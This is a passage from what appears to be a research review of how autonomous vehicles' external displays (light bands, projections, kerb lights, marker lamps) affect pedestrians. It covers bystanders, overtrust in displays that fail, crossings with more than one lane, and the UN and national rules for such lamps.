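Seven people found B's position harder because they had less time and had to decide alone. Five described A's position as difficult because they could see, and had to consider, both the AV and the other pedestrian.

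The experiment can't measure how much a neighbour changes behaviour, because nobody crossed alone. In *A Virtual Reality Study on the Interaction Between Multiple Pedestrians*, Feng, Xu and colleagues varied whether another pedestrian was present. They also let two people interact in real time in virtual reality, this time in a shared space, and varied the display, the AV's driving style and the road conditions. The presence of another pedestrian significantly affected how people moved as they crossed, and the pair's relative positions significantly affected the one further away. These results support the participants' impression that position matters, so findings from one arrangement of pedestrians may not apply to another.

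### The limits of the paired experiment

Twenty-five people are too few to detect small differences between displays. The glasses had the highest average score for feeling addressed, but their 0.4-point lead over the vehicle display could be due to chance. Twenty-three participants were under 35, 23 had used virtual reality before, and three had done research on AVs. Older people and children might respond differently, especially to glasses.

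The participants also knew what the displays meant, because the researchers had sent them a short video and description of each design the day before the experiment. Preparing participants this way is reasonable if AVs become common and people learn their signals, but the results don't show what someone would do the first time they encountered one.

The displays differed in content and timing as well as location. The glasses and kerb lights showed people whether crossing was safe, while the light band showed what the AV was doing, and started later. Moving the same message from the car to the kerb might therefore change less than the results suggest. Tran and colleagues used common colours and zebra crossings to reduce the differences between the designs, but they caution that the results may not apply to other vehicle, kerb or wearable displays.

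Virtual reality also gave every display ideal conditions. The glasses always located their wearer correctly, and sunlight never hid the projected crossing. There was only one vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show what C would do with a human-driven car in the nearer lane. The headsets didn't track participants' eyes, so there is no record of whether they looked at the AV, the display or each other before setting off.

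### One light for one rider and for everyone

A single display can combine a message for one person with messages for everyone. In *Designing Interactions with Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios*, Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and Worrall (2024) tested this on a small shared passenger pod at the University of Sydney, fitting a U-shaped strip of 145 LEDs around its front window. A waiting rider could identify their pod by the colour of the lights, and everyone could tell what the pod was doing from how the lights moved. Lights that swept to the side, for example, meant that it was pulling over. When a pedestrian walked in front, the whole strip lit up yellow.

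Fourteen people watched a 360° recording in virtual reality after a mock-up of a phone app told them to wait for a purple pod. They saw a pod with white lights drive past, then a blue one collect another rider, and finally a purple one approach them, slow down and stop for a pedestrian who crossed in front. The recording used the same pod for all three.

In interviews afterwards, ten participants mentioned the colour that identified their pod, and ten mentioned the yellow warning. Only one mentioned the gently pulsing white light that showed the pod was driving itself, and that person had ignored it because the pod wasn't theirs. Hoggenmueller and colleagues suggest that people pick out messages that matter to their goals or to safety. But the yellow signal was also the brightest and most sudden, which alone may explain why people noticed it.

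Colour was less successful at identifying the right rider. All but one of the participants had trouble telling purple from blue, and eight said there wouldn't be enough distinct colours for a busy pick-up area. Riders at least know from the app which colour to look for, but A, B and C have no assigned colours. An AV could use this method at a crossing only if it first sent each of them a message, and in that case it could send the whole message to their phones instead.

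Nobody objected to the yellow warning, even though it was meant for someone else, and nine participants said that watching the pod respond to other pedestrians had increased their trust. Participants could easily tell whom the warning was for, because that person was walking directly in front of the pod. At a kerb, B may have no such clue, since A and B are both standing still.

Some participants also used the pod's position to work out whom it had come for. Two said they recognised their ride mainly by how close it stopped. Another wasn't sure the pod had come for him, because it stopped several steps away. A vehicle can therefore address one person without a display by stopping close to them, but only at the end of the manoeuvre.

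### Light bands tested on one person at a time

Two experiments from 2026 tested light bands, although neither put a participant in B's position. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes a cyan strip at the bottom of an AV's windscreen. When the AV yielded, one segment brightened and moved along the strip towards the pedestrian's side. Thirty people in virtual reality pressed a button when they believed the AV was yielding to them. Half had first watched a three-minute explanation.

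Participants who had seen the explanation pressed the button 1.35 seconds sooner with the strip than without it, compared with 0.48 seconds sooner for those who had not. They also felt safer with the strip from the first trial, while the others reached the same level only after repeated encounters. People evidently have to learn what a light pointing at someone means, which makes the videos in the paired experiment more important.

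The researchers compared the moving segment with no signal, not with a strip that lit up evenly, so they couldn't separate the benefit of direction from the benefit of having any signal. Each participant was also the only pedestrian, so the experiment can't show whether B would recognise that the segment was pointing at A. Earlier calculations suggest this would be difficult until the AV was close.

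In the other experiment, by Colley and colleagues, pedestrians, cyclists and drivers met an AV with a band on all four sides. Across the three roles, the band reduced average mental demand from 10.2 to 7.8 on a 20-point scale. Pedestrians took an average of 13.4 seconds to step into the road when bystanders stood about 8 m away and 14.4 seconds when nobody was there, so the bystanders didn't slow them down. A cyclist crossing their path slowed them to an average of 18.1 seconds.

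This doesn't show that an undirected band works well around other people, because the bystanders didn't try to cross and the AV always stopped for the participant, so anyone who assumed that the band was for them was right. Colley and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they felt addressed. They did ask whether the surroundings had interfered with the AV's communication, and the answers didn't clearly differ between scenes with and without bystanders.

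### Which positions the evidence supports

The evidence is weakest for an undirected band that shows only that the AV is yielding. Such a band can help the person the AV is stopping for, and it seems to help different kinds of road user. But it can also encourage a nearby pedestrian to cross when the AV will drive past them, and delaying the signal didn't prevent two people from making that mistake. A display visible from all sides could avoid some of this risk if it also showed where the AV would stop.

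Showing the stopping point is therefore the best-supported addition to a vehicle display. It helped in two separate experiments with pedestrians standing near each other on the same pavement, and it doesn't require the AV to single out anyone. However, the experiments were run in a browser and in virtual reality, where a projected line can be sharp at any distance and in any weather.

Moving the message off the car worked best in the only direct comparison. With kerb lights and glasses, participants crossed sooner, found the task easier than with no display, and never refused to cross. Nobody reported near misses like those with the light band. The advantage probably came partly from earlier signals and more explicit messages, so the vehicle display is worth testing again with the same timing and an advance mark.

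Dietrich and colleagues preferred no signal to an undirected one, which is some support for adding no display. But people in the paired experiment waited several seconds after the AV had stopped and often wanted confirmation that it had seen them. For B, an unnecessary wait is much better than stepping out too soon, so crossing time alone isn't enough to choose between no display and an ambiguous one.

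The paired comparison included neither artificial eyes nor phones. Holländer and colleagues tested their phone app with videos that showed another pedestrian on the same side of the road, but they didn't compare the app with other displays. The good results for glasses may not carry over to phones, because people have to look down at them. To test artificial eyes fairly, researchers would have to put two people 10 m apart, turn the eyes towards one of them, and ask both, before the car reached the first person, whom it was looking at.

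## Do displays lead people to cross when they should not?

A pedestrian who thinks a signal meant for someone else is for them may step in front of a car that is not going to stop. A display may also be wrong, and people may trust it more than the car's motion. Even a correct display may distract pedestrians from another car. And when one person crosses because of a display, others may follow, including some who never saw the signal.

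### When the light is wrong

A display can be wrong because a lamp sticks on, a message reaches it late or the AV changes its plan. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to such errors. Their simulator at the University of Leeds is a 9 m long room where projectors create a street that people can walk around in. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each stood beside a single-lane road 50 times while an AV came round a bend at 48 km/h and either stopped or drove past. In three quarters of the encounters where it stopped, a thick white light band on its front and sides pulsed. The researchers had told participants that a lit band meant the car was yielding and that an unlit car might or might not yield.

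Before the 37th encounter, participants had seen the band light up 18 times, and the car had yielded each time. In the 37th, the band lit up but the car kept going. Of the 53 people whose results the researchers kept, 19 (36%) were in the road when the car passed. Only four had been in the road at any point during the 12 earlier encounters in which the car drove past with the band unlit.

Almost everyone had walked to the edge of the road and stopped. Those who went further did so soon after the light came on, and some stepped back when they noticed the car wasn't slowing. This suggests the light prompted them to step out. The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, which makes the contrast look sharper, but they report generally similar results for the full sample.

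After the failure, participants rated the risk at around 8 out of 10 and their trust in the car at around 2. Their trust largely recovered in the next encounter. When the band failed again 13 encounters later, five of the 53 participants were in the road.

The researchers had made the band brighter because some people in pilot tests overlooked the original. On a real street, a less conspicuous display would both mislead and help fewer people.

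### Why a later signal did not help

If people step out too soon, a designer could delay the signal until the car is already braking, so that pedestrians can check the signal against the braking. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also tested this, with a band that normally came on one second before the car began to brake for about half of the participants and one second after for the rest.

The later signal made no difference to the share of people in the road during the first failure (9 of 25 in the late group and 10 of 28 in the early group). During the second failure, five people in the late group and none in the early group were in the road.

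One second of braking may be too little for a pedestrian to check the display against. At the braking rates used in the experiment, after one second the car was 8 to 11 km/h slower and only 1.1 to 1.5 m behind where it would have been without braking. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group learned from the first failure to wait and see whether the car was slowing. The late group had less time to wait and still benefit from the signal.

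However, the comparison is flawed because the band came on when the car was 38 m away in both failures, regardless of the timing each group was used to. The early group was used to seeing it come on at about 46 or 56 m, and the late group at about 21 or 31 m. The false signal was therefore unusually early for the late group, and the car's distance may have encouraged them to cross. The experiment does not support later activation, but a fairer test would keep each group's usual timing.

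### Trust after several failures

Overtrust is trust that goes beyond what a system can do. To avoid it, pedestrians have to lower their trust when a display proves unreliable. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) examined whether they do, with 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over.

Participants watched videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park and imagined walking across an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would give way. In the first 18 videos, the light always matched the car's movement. In six of the next 18, it did not. The car either signalled it would give way and then drove straight on, or kept the steady light on while turning into the space.

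| | Before the videos | After 18 correct videos | After 18 videos, six of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1–7 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness, −2 to 2 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety, 1–7 | – | 5.69 | 4.22 |

Trust fell below its starting level, which is sensible given that the display was wrong a third of the time, but people still rated the display as useful. Older participants trusted it more overall, with an average of 5.17 compared with 4.29, and their usefulness ratings fell less after the failures. That could be a problem, because older people are more likely to be severely injured when a car hits them.

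These are ratings, so they don't show whether older people would have been more likely to step out. The turn indicator came on with the sweeping light, so both signals were wrong when the car then drove straight on, and some of the lost trust may have been in the indicator. Hensch and colleagues conclude that people took account of the car's movement as well as the light, as participants in most of the earlier experiments on motion did.

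### Watching one lane and missing the other

A display that works correctly can still cause problems on a road with more than one lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful* reports an experiment in which 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of AVs in virtual reality while a headset tracked their eyes. The cars moved at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In each of the 18 trials, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had either no display, vehicle-centred messages ("Braking" or "Driving") or pedestrian-centred messages ("Walk" or "Stop").

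Displays in a single lane helped people decide. Participants waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing when neither lane had displays. When only the nearer lane had displays, they waited 8.9 seconds with vehicle-centred messages and 7.6 seconds with pedestrian-centred ones. When both lanes had displays, the average wait was 13.4 to 15.0 seconds, depending on the combination, and people found the task more demanding.

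Displays also changed where people looked. Before crossing, participants spent 17% of their car-watching time looking at the further lane when neither lane had displays. This rose to 34% when only the further lane had vehicle-centred messages, and to 27% when it had pedestrian-centred ones instead. People who looked more at the further lane were more likely to have a close call in the nearer one.

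The researchers measured how soon a car reached the spot where a participant had just crossed. In the nearer lane, the average was 2.6 seconds with no displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with each of the eight combinations of displays. A smaller margin leaves less time to correct a mistake, although some of this reduction may be harmless, because people who know a car is yielding can reasonably cross while it is still rolling.

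### Whether "Braking" misleads fewer people than "Walk"

The same experiment tested vehicle-centred wording, another common reply to the overtrust criticism. The researchers counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the cars that were driving on and also unusually little time waiting for them. They set the thresholds using trials in which the cars giving way had no display. The table gives the percentage of the 45 participants who met this definition.

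| Cars giving way | Cars driving on | Nearer lane gives way | Further lane gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking" | No display | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| "Walk" | No display | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 4.4% | 46.7% |

In the street with A, B and C, the other car has a human driver, so the closest match is the rows where the cars driving on have no display. With the AV in the nearer lane, as it is for A, "Walk" misled 42% of people and "Braking" misled 16%. With the AV in the further lane, as it is for C, the figures were 53% and 11%. This is good evidence for vehicle-centred wording, such as "Braking", while AVs share the road with ordinary cars.

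The advantage didn't hold when every car had a display. When the car in the nearer lane gave way, "Braking" misled about 30% of people and "Walk" 4%. The researchers think that people rely less on the first signal when the other cars have displays too, and that pedestrian-centred messages like "Walk" are easier to understand. These ideas don't explain why "Braking" misled more people when the other cars also had displays than when they had none.

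Pedestrians counted as "misled" if they hurried, even if no car hit them. A person who reads "Stop" at a glance might also look only briefly at that car. However, being misled was associated with more close calls in whichever lane the traffic was not giving way.

### Several cars signalling at once

Reading several displays also took extra effort in an experiment with projected paths. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, designed a projection that shows where an AV will go in the next three seconds, or about 8 m at its top speed of 10 km/h. Eighteen people walked through a virtual copy of a shared space on a university campus. They met several AVs without projections, several with projections, and a single AV with a projection.

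With several AVs present, the projections raised ratings of safety and trust and reduced workload. Participants found the task easier still with a single signalling AV, but their ratings of safety and trust didn't differ significantly from those with several. Seven participants had trouble telling that a car was slowing or stopping when several paths were visible. Nine said they trusted the cars less when the cars changed what they were doing, because they couldn't interpret the projections quickly enough.

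The experiment had no condition with a single AV and no projection, so the lower workload may come from having fewer cars to avoid rather than fewer displays to read. The researchers also relied on ratings and interviews, so the results don't show whether anyone walked into a car's path. The comparison with no projections is more useful. It suggests that several displays can be tiring to read but still better than none.

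Eight participants objected that the projected paths invaded their space. The design is intended to let either the pedestrian or the AV give way. A projection can therefore lead people to stay out of a car's path rather than step into it.

### One signal for every lane

If pedestrians find several displays hard to combine, the cars could combine the information and show one result. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* tested this with 32 people on a virtual two-lane street. An AV in the nearer lane always stopped for them. In the further lane, an AV stopped, a human-driven car stopped, or no vehicle stopped.

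With unlinked displays, each AV projected a green zebra crossing over its own lane when it stopped. With linked displays, only one AV projected a crossing, which was red while the other lane was dangerous and turned green when both lanes were safe. The researchers intended the red crossing to mean "go carefully". They also synchronised the light bands on the AVs and added an animated Wi-Fi symbol to show that the cars were connected.

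| | No display | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 96 trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Average time before setting off, in seconds | 12.8 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

All the collisions happened in the further lane. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that linking made the street more dangerous, but it gives no sign that linking made it safer either. Participants felt safer with either kind of display than with none, although neither reduced collisions.

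When asked what had gone wrong after each collision, participants attributed 13 of the 29 collisions to misjudging the distance or the time they needed, partly because of the limits of virtual reality, and 10 to assuming that a vehicle would stop or slow down. Only three came from misreading a display, all involving the unlinked green crossing, which people thought covered the whole street. Linking seems to have removed that misunderstanding but not the more common mistakes.

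Some participants crossed even when the signal never turned green. When no car in the further lane stopped, the linked crossing stayed red throughout, yet cars hit participants six times in 32 trials. The design may have contributed, because it combined red, which usually means stop, with a zebra crossing, which suggests that people can walk. One participant said it "resembled a zebra crossing, so I crossed". Others saw no reason to wait in front of a car that had already stopped.

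The further lane also had large gaps between cars, so ignoring the red was not always a mistake. The researchers included this case to represent a system that becomes cautious when its connection is weak. People will probably learn to ignore a signal that often stays red when they can see that the road is clear.

### What linked cars have to know and agree on

One car can safely signal on behalf of other traffic only if it has detected every vehicle that could reach the pedestrian. A pedestrian walking at 4.4 km/h, the speed used earlier, takes about 5.9 seconds to cross two 3.6 m lanes. A car at 50 km/h covers 82 m in that time, or 120 m if the pedestrian walks at 3 km/h. The signalling car has to check at least that far up each lane, including areas where something blocks its sensors.

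It then has to determine what each of those vehicles will do. Another AV can report that it plans to stop, but a human-driven car usually reports nothing, so an AV has to detect the car and predict its movements. It can reliably predict that the car will stop only once the car has almost done so. This is C's difficulty, and linking the AVs to each other doesn't solve it.

The cars also need to share where they intend to stop, as well as whether they intend to stop. An AV coming the other way reaches A's crossing point before B's. If it plans to stop for B, it will drive across A's path, so a green signal for A would be wrong even if the AV had correctly reported that it was "stopping".

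Every stopped car must stay where it is until the pedestrian has left the road, and any car that arrives later must follow the same rule. The cars must also agree on which one projects the crossing. If a message gets lost, two cars may each project one, or none may. The safest rule is to withhold permission to cross whenever a report is missing or out of date, although this makes the signal overcautious when the network is poor.

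Linked AVs could also coordinate to stop in both lanes. Three participants who had read about the linked cars expected this, and trusted them less when the second AV drove on. Between AVs, coordinated braking could serve much of the same purpose as a linked display. The display would matter most when one of the vehicles isn't part of the network.

### Showing where the danger is

Unlike a red signal over the whole crossing, the projected lane bars described earlier show pedestrians which car to look out for, because each lane has its own colour. Potential collisions with other vehicles were rarer with the bars.

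Li and colleagues also recorded when people felt safe. In the first eight seconds, participants were more cautious with the bars than with a projection about the AV alone. The projection seems to have led some people to feel safe too early and then change their minds. When the stopped vehicles moved off again, people with the bars also stopped feeling safe sooner. They reported less frustration and rated their own performance more highly, and they did not find the task significantly more mentally demanding.

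This supports withholding reassurance when another lane is unsafe, as long as the display shows where the risk is. With the kerb lights in an earlier experiment, people also tended to wait until both lanes were clear. In both designs, pedestrians could tell which part of the street the warning referred to.

The evidence that the bars directed people's attention is weaker, because the researchers counted a vehicle as observed whenever it was anywhere in the participant's view. The bars also create a new risk of overtrust. If the AV's sensors miss a car behind a lorry, that car's lane may appear green, and a pedestrian who has learned to rely on the bars may not check the lane. Li and colleagues warn that people could take the guidance as a guarantee of safety.

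### Following someone into the road

People can also cross too soon because someone else has started to cross. A misleading display can therefore affect pedestrians who didn't see it because they were looking at a phone or standing behind a van.

There is little direct evidence that displays lead people to cross when they should not. Few researchers have studied groups, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with separate pedestrians, and the results depend on what the other person does. Virtual bystanders who stayed on the pavement did not slow participants down, but about half of the people in the paired experiment said that their neighbour, who could start crossing at any moment, had influenced them.

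Feng and colleagues also found that pedestrians influenced each other in a shared space, but they may not have been copying each other, since people also adjust their path to avoid bumping into others. *Are eHMIs always helpful* cites Hübner and colleagues (2024) as finding that other pedestrians similarly affect how people behave and how risky a crossing seems.

A second pedestrian could make a false signal more or less dangerous. Suppose two people stand together when a display fails, and each would have a 36% chance of stepping out if they were alone, as in the Leeds experiment. If they decide independently, both step out in 13% of cases. If each always follows the other into the road, both step out whenever either would have, which is 59% of cases. If each instead holds back whenever the other does, both still step out in 13% of cases, but neither steps out without the other. Real pairs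 probably fall between these two extremes.

Following another pedestrian into the road can be dangerous even when the first person is right to cross. On the street with A and B, suppose A trusts the display and steps out one second after the AV begins to brake. A is safe if the AV stops short of A as planned. But if B copies A a second later, the AV reaches B about 0.3 seconds after B steps out, still moving at 25 km/h. B would need to know that A being able to cross safely did not mean B could too.

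No experiment described here compares people crossing alone with people crossing in company when a display fails. To test this, researchers could have a participant's companion step into the road on a false signal and measure how often the participant follows. A second version, in which the companion stays on the curb, would show whether the companion's caution protects the participant.

### Whether training would help

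Advocates of displays often reply that people could learn how far to trust them. The linked-display experiment tested part of this claim. Three days beforehand, the researchers explained to half of the participants how linked displays work and checked that they had understood. These participants had 13 of the 29 collisions, and the others had 16. The explanation did not significantly affect how safe participants felt or how hard they found the task, and those who received it rated the cars' behaviour as less understandable and predictable than the others did.

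The explanation misled one participant, who assumed that the unlinked green crossing also covered both lanes and was hit by a car in the second. People who learn one company's signals could make the same mistake with another company's, especially if the two look alike.

None of these experiments taught participants that displays can fail, and Hensch and colleagues did not mention possible malfunctions to theirs. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may come on for somebody else or for a crossing further along the road, but they did not test this.

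People seem to learn from experiencing a failure. In Leeds, the number of people in the road fell from 19 to 5 between the first false signal and the second, and people waited longer even when the display was right. A simulator could provide that experience safely. It is less clear how long the lesson would last, because both failures came within one hour-long session, and a display that is right thousands of times in a row would give people little reason to keep checking.

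### What a virtual street leaves out

Participants in these experiments knew that the cars could not hurt them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded people who repeatedly walked in front of moving cars, behavior the researchers considered unrealistic. In the linked-display experiment, about one trial in ten ended in a collision, a far higher rate than people would accept on a real road. The 36% who were in the road when the band failed is therefore not an estimate for real streets.

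Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because people had nothing to fear in any of them. Fear could still change these comparisons, because people may watch a real approaching car's speed more closely and rely less on the light, as they did when a display on a real car contradicted the car's movement.

The simulated vehicles also lacked emergency braking, which an AV should have. In the linked-display experiment, the researchers switched it off so that they could attribute collisions to the displays. In Leeds, the car would have been about 25 m from a person who stepped out one second after the false signal. If it had detected them at once, reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in about 16 m. If the person had stepped out after two seconds, the car would have been 11 m away, and the same response would still have left it hitting them at about 28 km/h.

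## What operators have put on the road and what the rules allow

Companies with automated vehicles on public roads have had to decide whether to add a display, and which kind, before researchers have settled these questions. Their vehicles operate in rain and sunlight, among people who have never been taught the signals, and every added lamp must comply with vehicle regulations. Most companies have chosen either a simple signal that everyone can see or no added display.

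### How a wide choice of designs narrowed

The 2026 analysis by Tran and colleagues compares what researchers have studied with what companies have built and what regulators allow. The team searched four databases in July 2025, screened 1,961 records and kept 512. They found another 108 in the reference lists of earlier reviews. Of these 620 publications, 563 dealt mainly with eHMIs, and one researcher sorted them by topic. The team also searched the websites and press coverage of 47 companies and collected the regulations and standards that the publications mentioned.

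| Topic | Studies |
|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or several vehicles | 43 |
| Position of the display on the vehicle | 15 |
| Addressing particular road users | 13 |
| Places where AVs already operate | 10 |
| Legibility at different distances and sizes | 6 |

Eighty-nine studies examined what a message should convey, and 88 examined the vehicle's motion. The number of studies on several road users grew from two in 2019 to 11 in 2024, but few researchers have studied how to address one person among several.

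Companies first patented a wide range of ideas. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent it applied for in 2013, covers a vehicle that detects someone about to cross, decides how to respond and announces its decision with a sign, lights, a loudspeaker or a mechanical signalling device. Tran and colleagues found six more patents. Those from Lyft and Uber describe displays that adapt to the position of the person looking at them, which is close to what A, B and C need. One from General Motors covers responses to pedestrians who deliberately obstruct the car, from warning them to notifying the authorities. Patents are a poor guide to a company's plans, because companies also take them out to reserve ideas they may never use.

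The team also found 31 concept designs and 14 deployed ones, four of them on delivery robots. The concepts included projected crossings, artificial eyes and advertising screens. The deployed designs were mostly lights and basic sounds, and regulations covered an even smaller set. Tran and colleagues compare this narrowing to a funnel and see it as convergence on safe, practical designs.

The designs on the road are less varied than those in the literature, partly because there are only 14 deployments and hundreds of publications. Operators may also have chosen designs because they were cheap or easy to fit, not because pedestrians understood them better. Some deployed delivery robots have had artificial eyes, but misunderstanding a delivery robot is less dangerous than misunderstanding a car.

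### What people see on today's vehicles

In 2018, companies were trying different signals. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) described a blinking screen above the windscreen of Ford's test cars and English text on the sides of Drive.ai's vans. The industry had no standard for such signals and had not agreed that AVs needed them. The table shows what Tran and colleagues found on passenger vehicles since then.

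| Company | What people outside see or hear |
|---|---|
| Waymo | A roof display that identifies the car to its rider (2020) and warns other road users (2023) |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary turn signals |
| Mercedes-Benz | Turquoise lamps that show the car is driving itself |
| Navya, Drive.ai | Text, symbols or emoji, sometimes with sound |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn, used according to local custom |
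| Baidu Apollo, Pony.ai | No documented display in wide use |

Like the coloured lights on the Sydney pod, Waymo's first roof display relied on the waiting rider knowing what to look for.

According to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*, Waymo planned to start with two messages for other road users. Tran and colleagues describe yellow and green icons that warn of people crossing or of riders getting in and out. Waymo explains in *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) that the rider icon also warns others that a door might open. The icon appears on the existing housing of the laser scanner on the roof.

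The door warning works well as a broadcast because it is true for everyone who sees it. The warning about people crossing could also help C, if the driver in the other lane sees it and slows down. Neither icon shows where the car will stop, so B would still have to judge that from the car's motion.

The blank entry for the Chinese fleets is less certain than the others because Tran and colleagues included only publications in English, and they acknowledge that AV operations in China are sparsely documented. If large fleets do operate there with no added display, then AVs can provide a service without one, but that doesn't show whether pedestrians wait longer or make more mistakes around vehicles without displays.

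### Whether deployed displays have helped

Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation* reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than a human benchmark, over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That figure reflects the whole driving system, including how early it detects people and how cautiously it drives, so it does not show whether the roof display helped.

No operator appears to have published data on how its display affects pedestrians. A company could measure this by switching the pedestrian messages off on some of its cars, then comparing how long people waited and how often they stepped out before the car stopped. The comparison would have to include bystanders as well as the person the car was stopping for.

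The closest thing to an official evaluation is a South Korean government project that ran from 2021 to 2026 and included road demonstrations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, the project's researchers presented their results to a UN task force in September 2026. Projected messages cut 3.64 seconds from the time people took to decide whether to cross, and everyone who saw a yielding message decided to cross. The share of people who trusted automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%.

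That result would be good for A but alarming for B. The summary doesn't mention any test in which the message was meant for another pedestrian.

### "Automated" is not the same message as "yielding"

Regulators have concentrated on a simpler signal, the automated driving marker lamp, which lights up when the vehicle is driving itself and goes out when a person takes over. The Mercedes-Benz lamps work this way. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a recommended practice for marker lamps in 2019, and China drafted a national standard in 2023. Singapore's 2024 rules for AVs require distinctive lighting to show when the vehicle is driving itself.

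A marker lamp stays lit whether the AV is driving past, braking or standing still, so A, B and C can't tell from it whether the car will stop. Unlike the pulsing band in the earlier example, it wouldn't make B more confident that the AV was stopping for B, unless B believes that automated cars are more likely to stop than human drivers. Some people probably believe this, so even a lamp that shows only that the car is automated could encourage them to step out.

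The lamp is most useful on a car that a person can also drive, because such a car may look the same in both modes. Vehicles that always drive themselves may not need it. The specification ISO/PAS 23735:2025 gives design guidance on visual signals for these vehicles. The scope published in BSI's *Road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* assumes that their unusual design will make it obvious that they are automated. The guidance, which does not require companies to fit a display, covers cars, lorries and buses and recommends that designers consider children, older people and people with disabilities.

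UN experts are now drafting binding technical requirements for marker lamps for automated driving systems (ADS). The June 2026 version, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), comes from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts. It specifies blue-green lamps at the front and rear that switch on automatically and cannot be operated by hand. A front lamp would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night. The maximum is less than 1% of the 50,000 candela assumed earlier for a headlamp on full beam, but people look straight at a marker lamp, whereas a projector has to light up the road.

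Experts have not settled which directions the lamps must cover. At an October 2025 meeting hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), France, Japan and representatives of parts suppliers supported lamps that pedestrians as well as the police could see from all round, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025). A later proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs made side lamps optional on most vehicles. In September 2026, GTB still listed roof-mounted lamps as an open question, although a roof lamp is the one C would be most likely to see over another car.

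Whether the lamp may pulse matters more for B. In several of the experiments described earlier, a steady blue-green band meant that the car was automated and a pulsing one meant that it was yielding. UNECE's *TF AVSR*, a status report from April 2026, lists pulsing as undecided. If regulators allowed marker lamps to pulse just to attract attention, anyone who had learned the signals from the experiments could think a passing car was yielding.

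Japan proposed a steady light in October 2026. The lamp would dim at night and switch off on whichever side the turn signal is flashing, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A steady light avoids being mistaken for a yielding signal, but it also prevents manufacturers from using the same lamp for both messages. A separate yielding signal would need a different colour or position for people to tell the two apart.

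Japan's stated reasons for the lamp were public acceptance, traffic management and law enforcement. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving distinguishable from outside the vehicle. This support is a reason to fit the lamp, though it doesn't show whether the lamp helps pedestrians cross.

The lamps' colour is also in dispute. The European Commission and the Netherlands expressed reservations about turquoise at the October meeting, and the UN lighting group asked its task force to prepare an official document for the next session. Under the proposals, each country would decide whether to require or prohibit the lamps, so a car might have to switch them off when it crosses a border.

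The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, has suggested that AVs identify themselves by radio instead of with the lamp, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would work for police equipment and other vehicles, but pedestrians would need a device to receive the signal.

### Limits on lamps and projections

A company that wants to show "yielding" has to work within rules written for ordinary vehicles. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 restricts the colour, position, intensity and activation pattern of exterior lamps. Canada has a similar standard. A band that runs around the whole car and pulses cyan when the car yields raises questions under all four restrictions, even if it performs well in virtual reality. The US manual on road signs and signals also sets conventions for colours and symbols, and a display that imitates a pedestrian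 signal could make those conventions less clear.

Tran and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white symbols in road projections. This would rule out the green zebra crossings and coloured lane bars used in the experiments, but a white line at the AV's stopping point would meet the colour limit. The regulation does not specify the shape of the symbols, so two manufacturers could mark the same stopping point differently.

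Meeting the colour limit might not be enough for approval. In April 2025, a UN working group proposed a "prohibited if not allowed" principle for UN Regulation No. 48, which governs the lamps fitted to a vehicle. According to UNECE, a vehicle could not be approved under the regulation if it had any lighting device or function that the regulation didn't mention. Warning lamps and new technologies approved through a special procedure would be exempt. A manufacturer would then need that procedure, or an amendment to the regulation, before its vehicles could project a stopping line.

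Such amendments can move slowly, as the case of projected turn signals shows. Draft provisions summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let a car project its turn signal onto the road. They specify where the projection may fall, require it to flash in time with the lamp, and limit its use according to the car's speed and gear. In April 2026, the lighting group deferred the idea to its next session and noted concerns from representatives of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A line that shows where an AV will stop would have to go through the same process, without the advantage of a meaning people already know.

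Tran and colleagues suggest that regulators fix a small set of common features and let companies add to it. They compare this with turn signals, whose colour and flash rate are tightly regulated while manufacturers vary the style. On the street with A, B and C, all automated cars could share a single signal for "coming to a stop", and companies could choose whether to add the stopping line. The marker-lamp drafts would standardise only the signal for "automated".

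### What the UN rules of June 2026 leave out

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking vehicles. The regulations do not cover eHMIs. In May, the drafting group had listed provisions on external interfaces among the items missing from the first versions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

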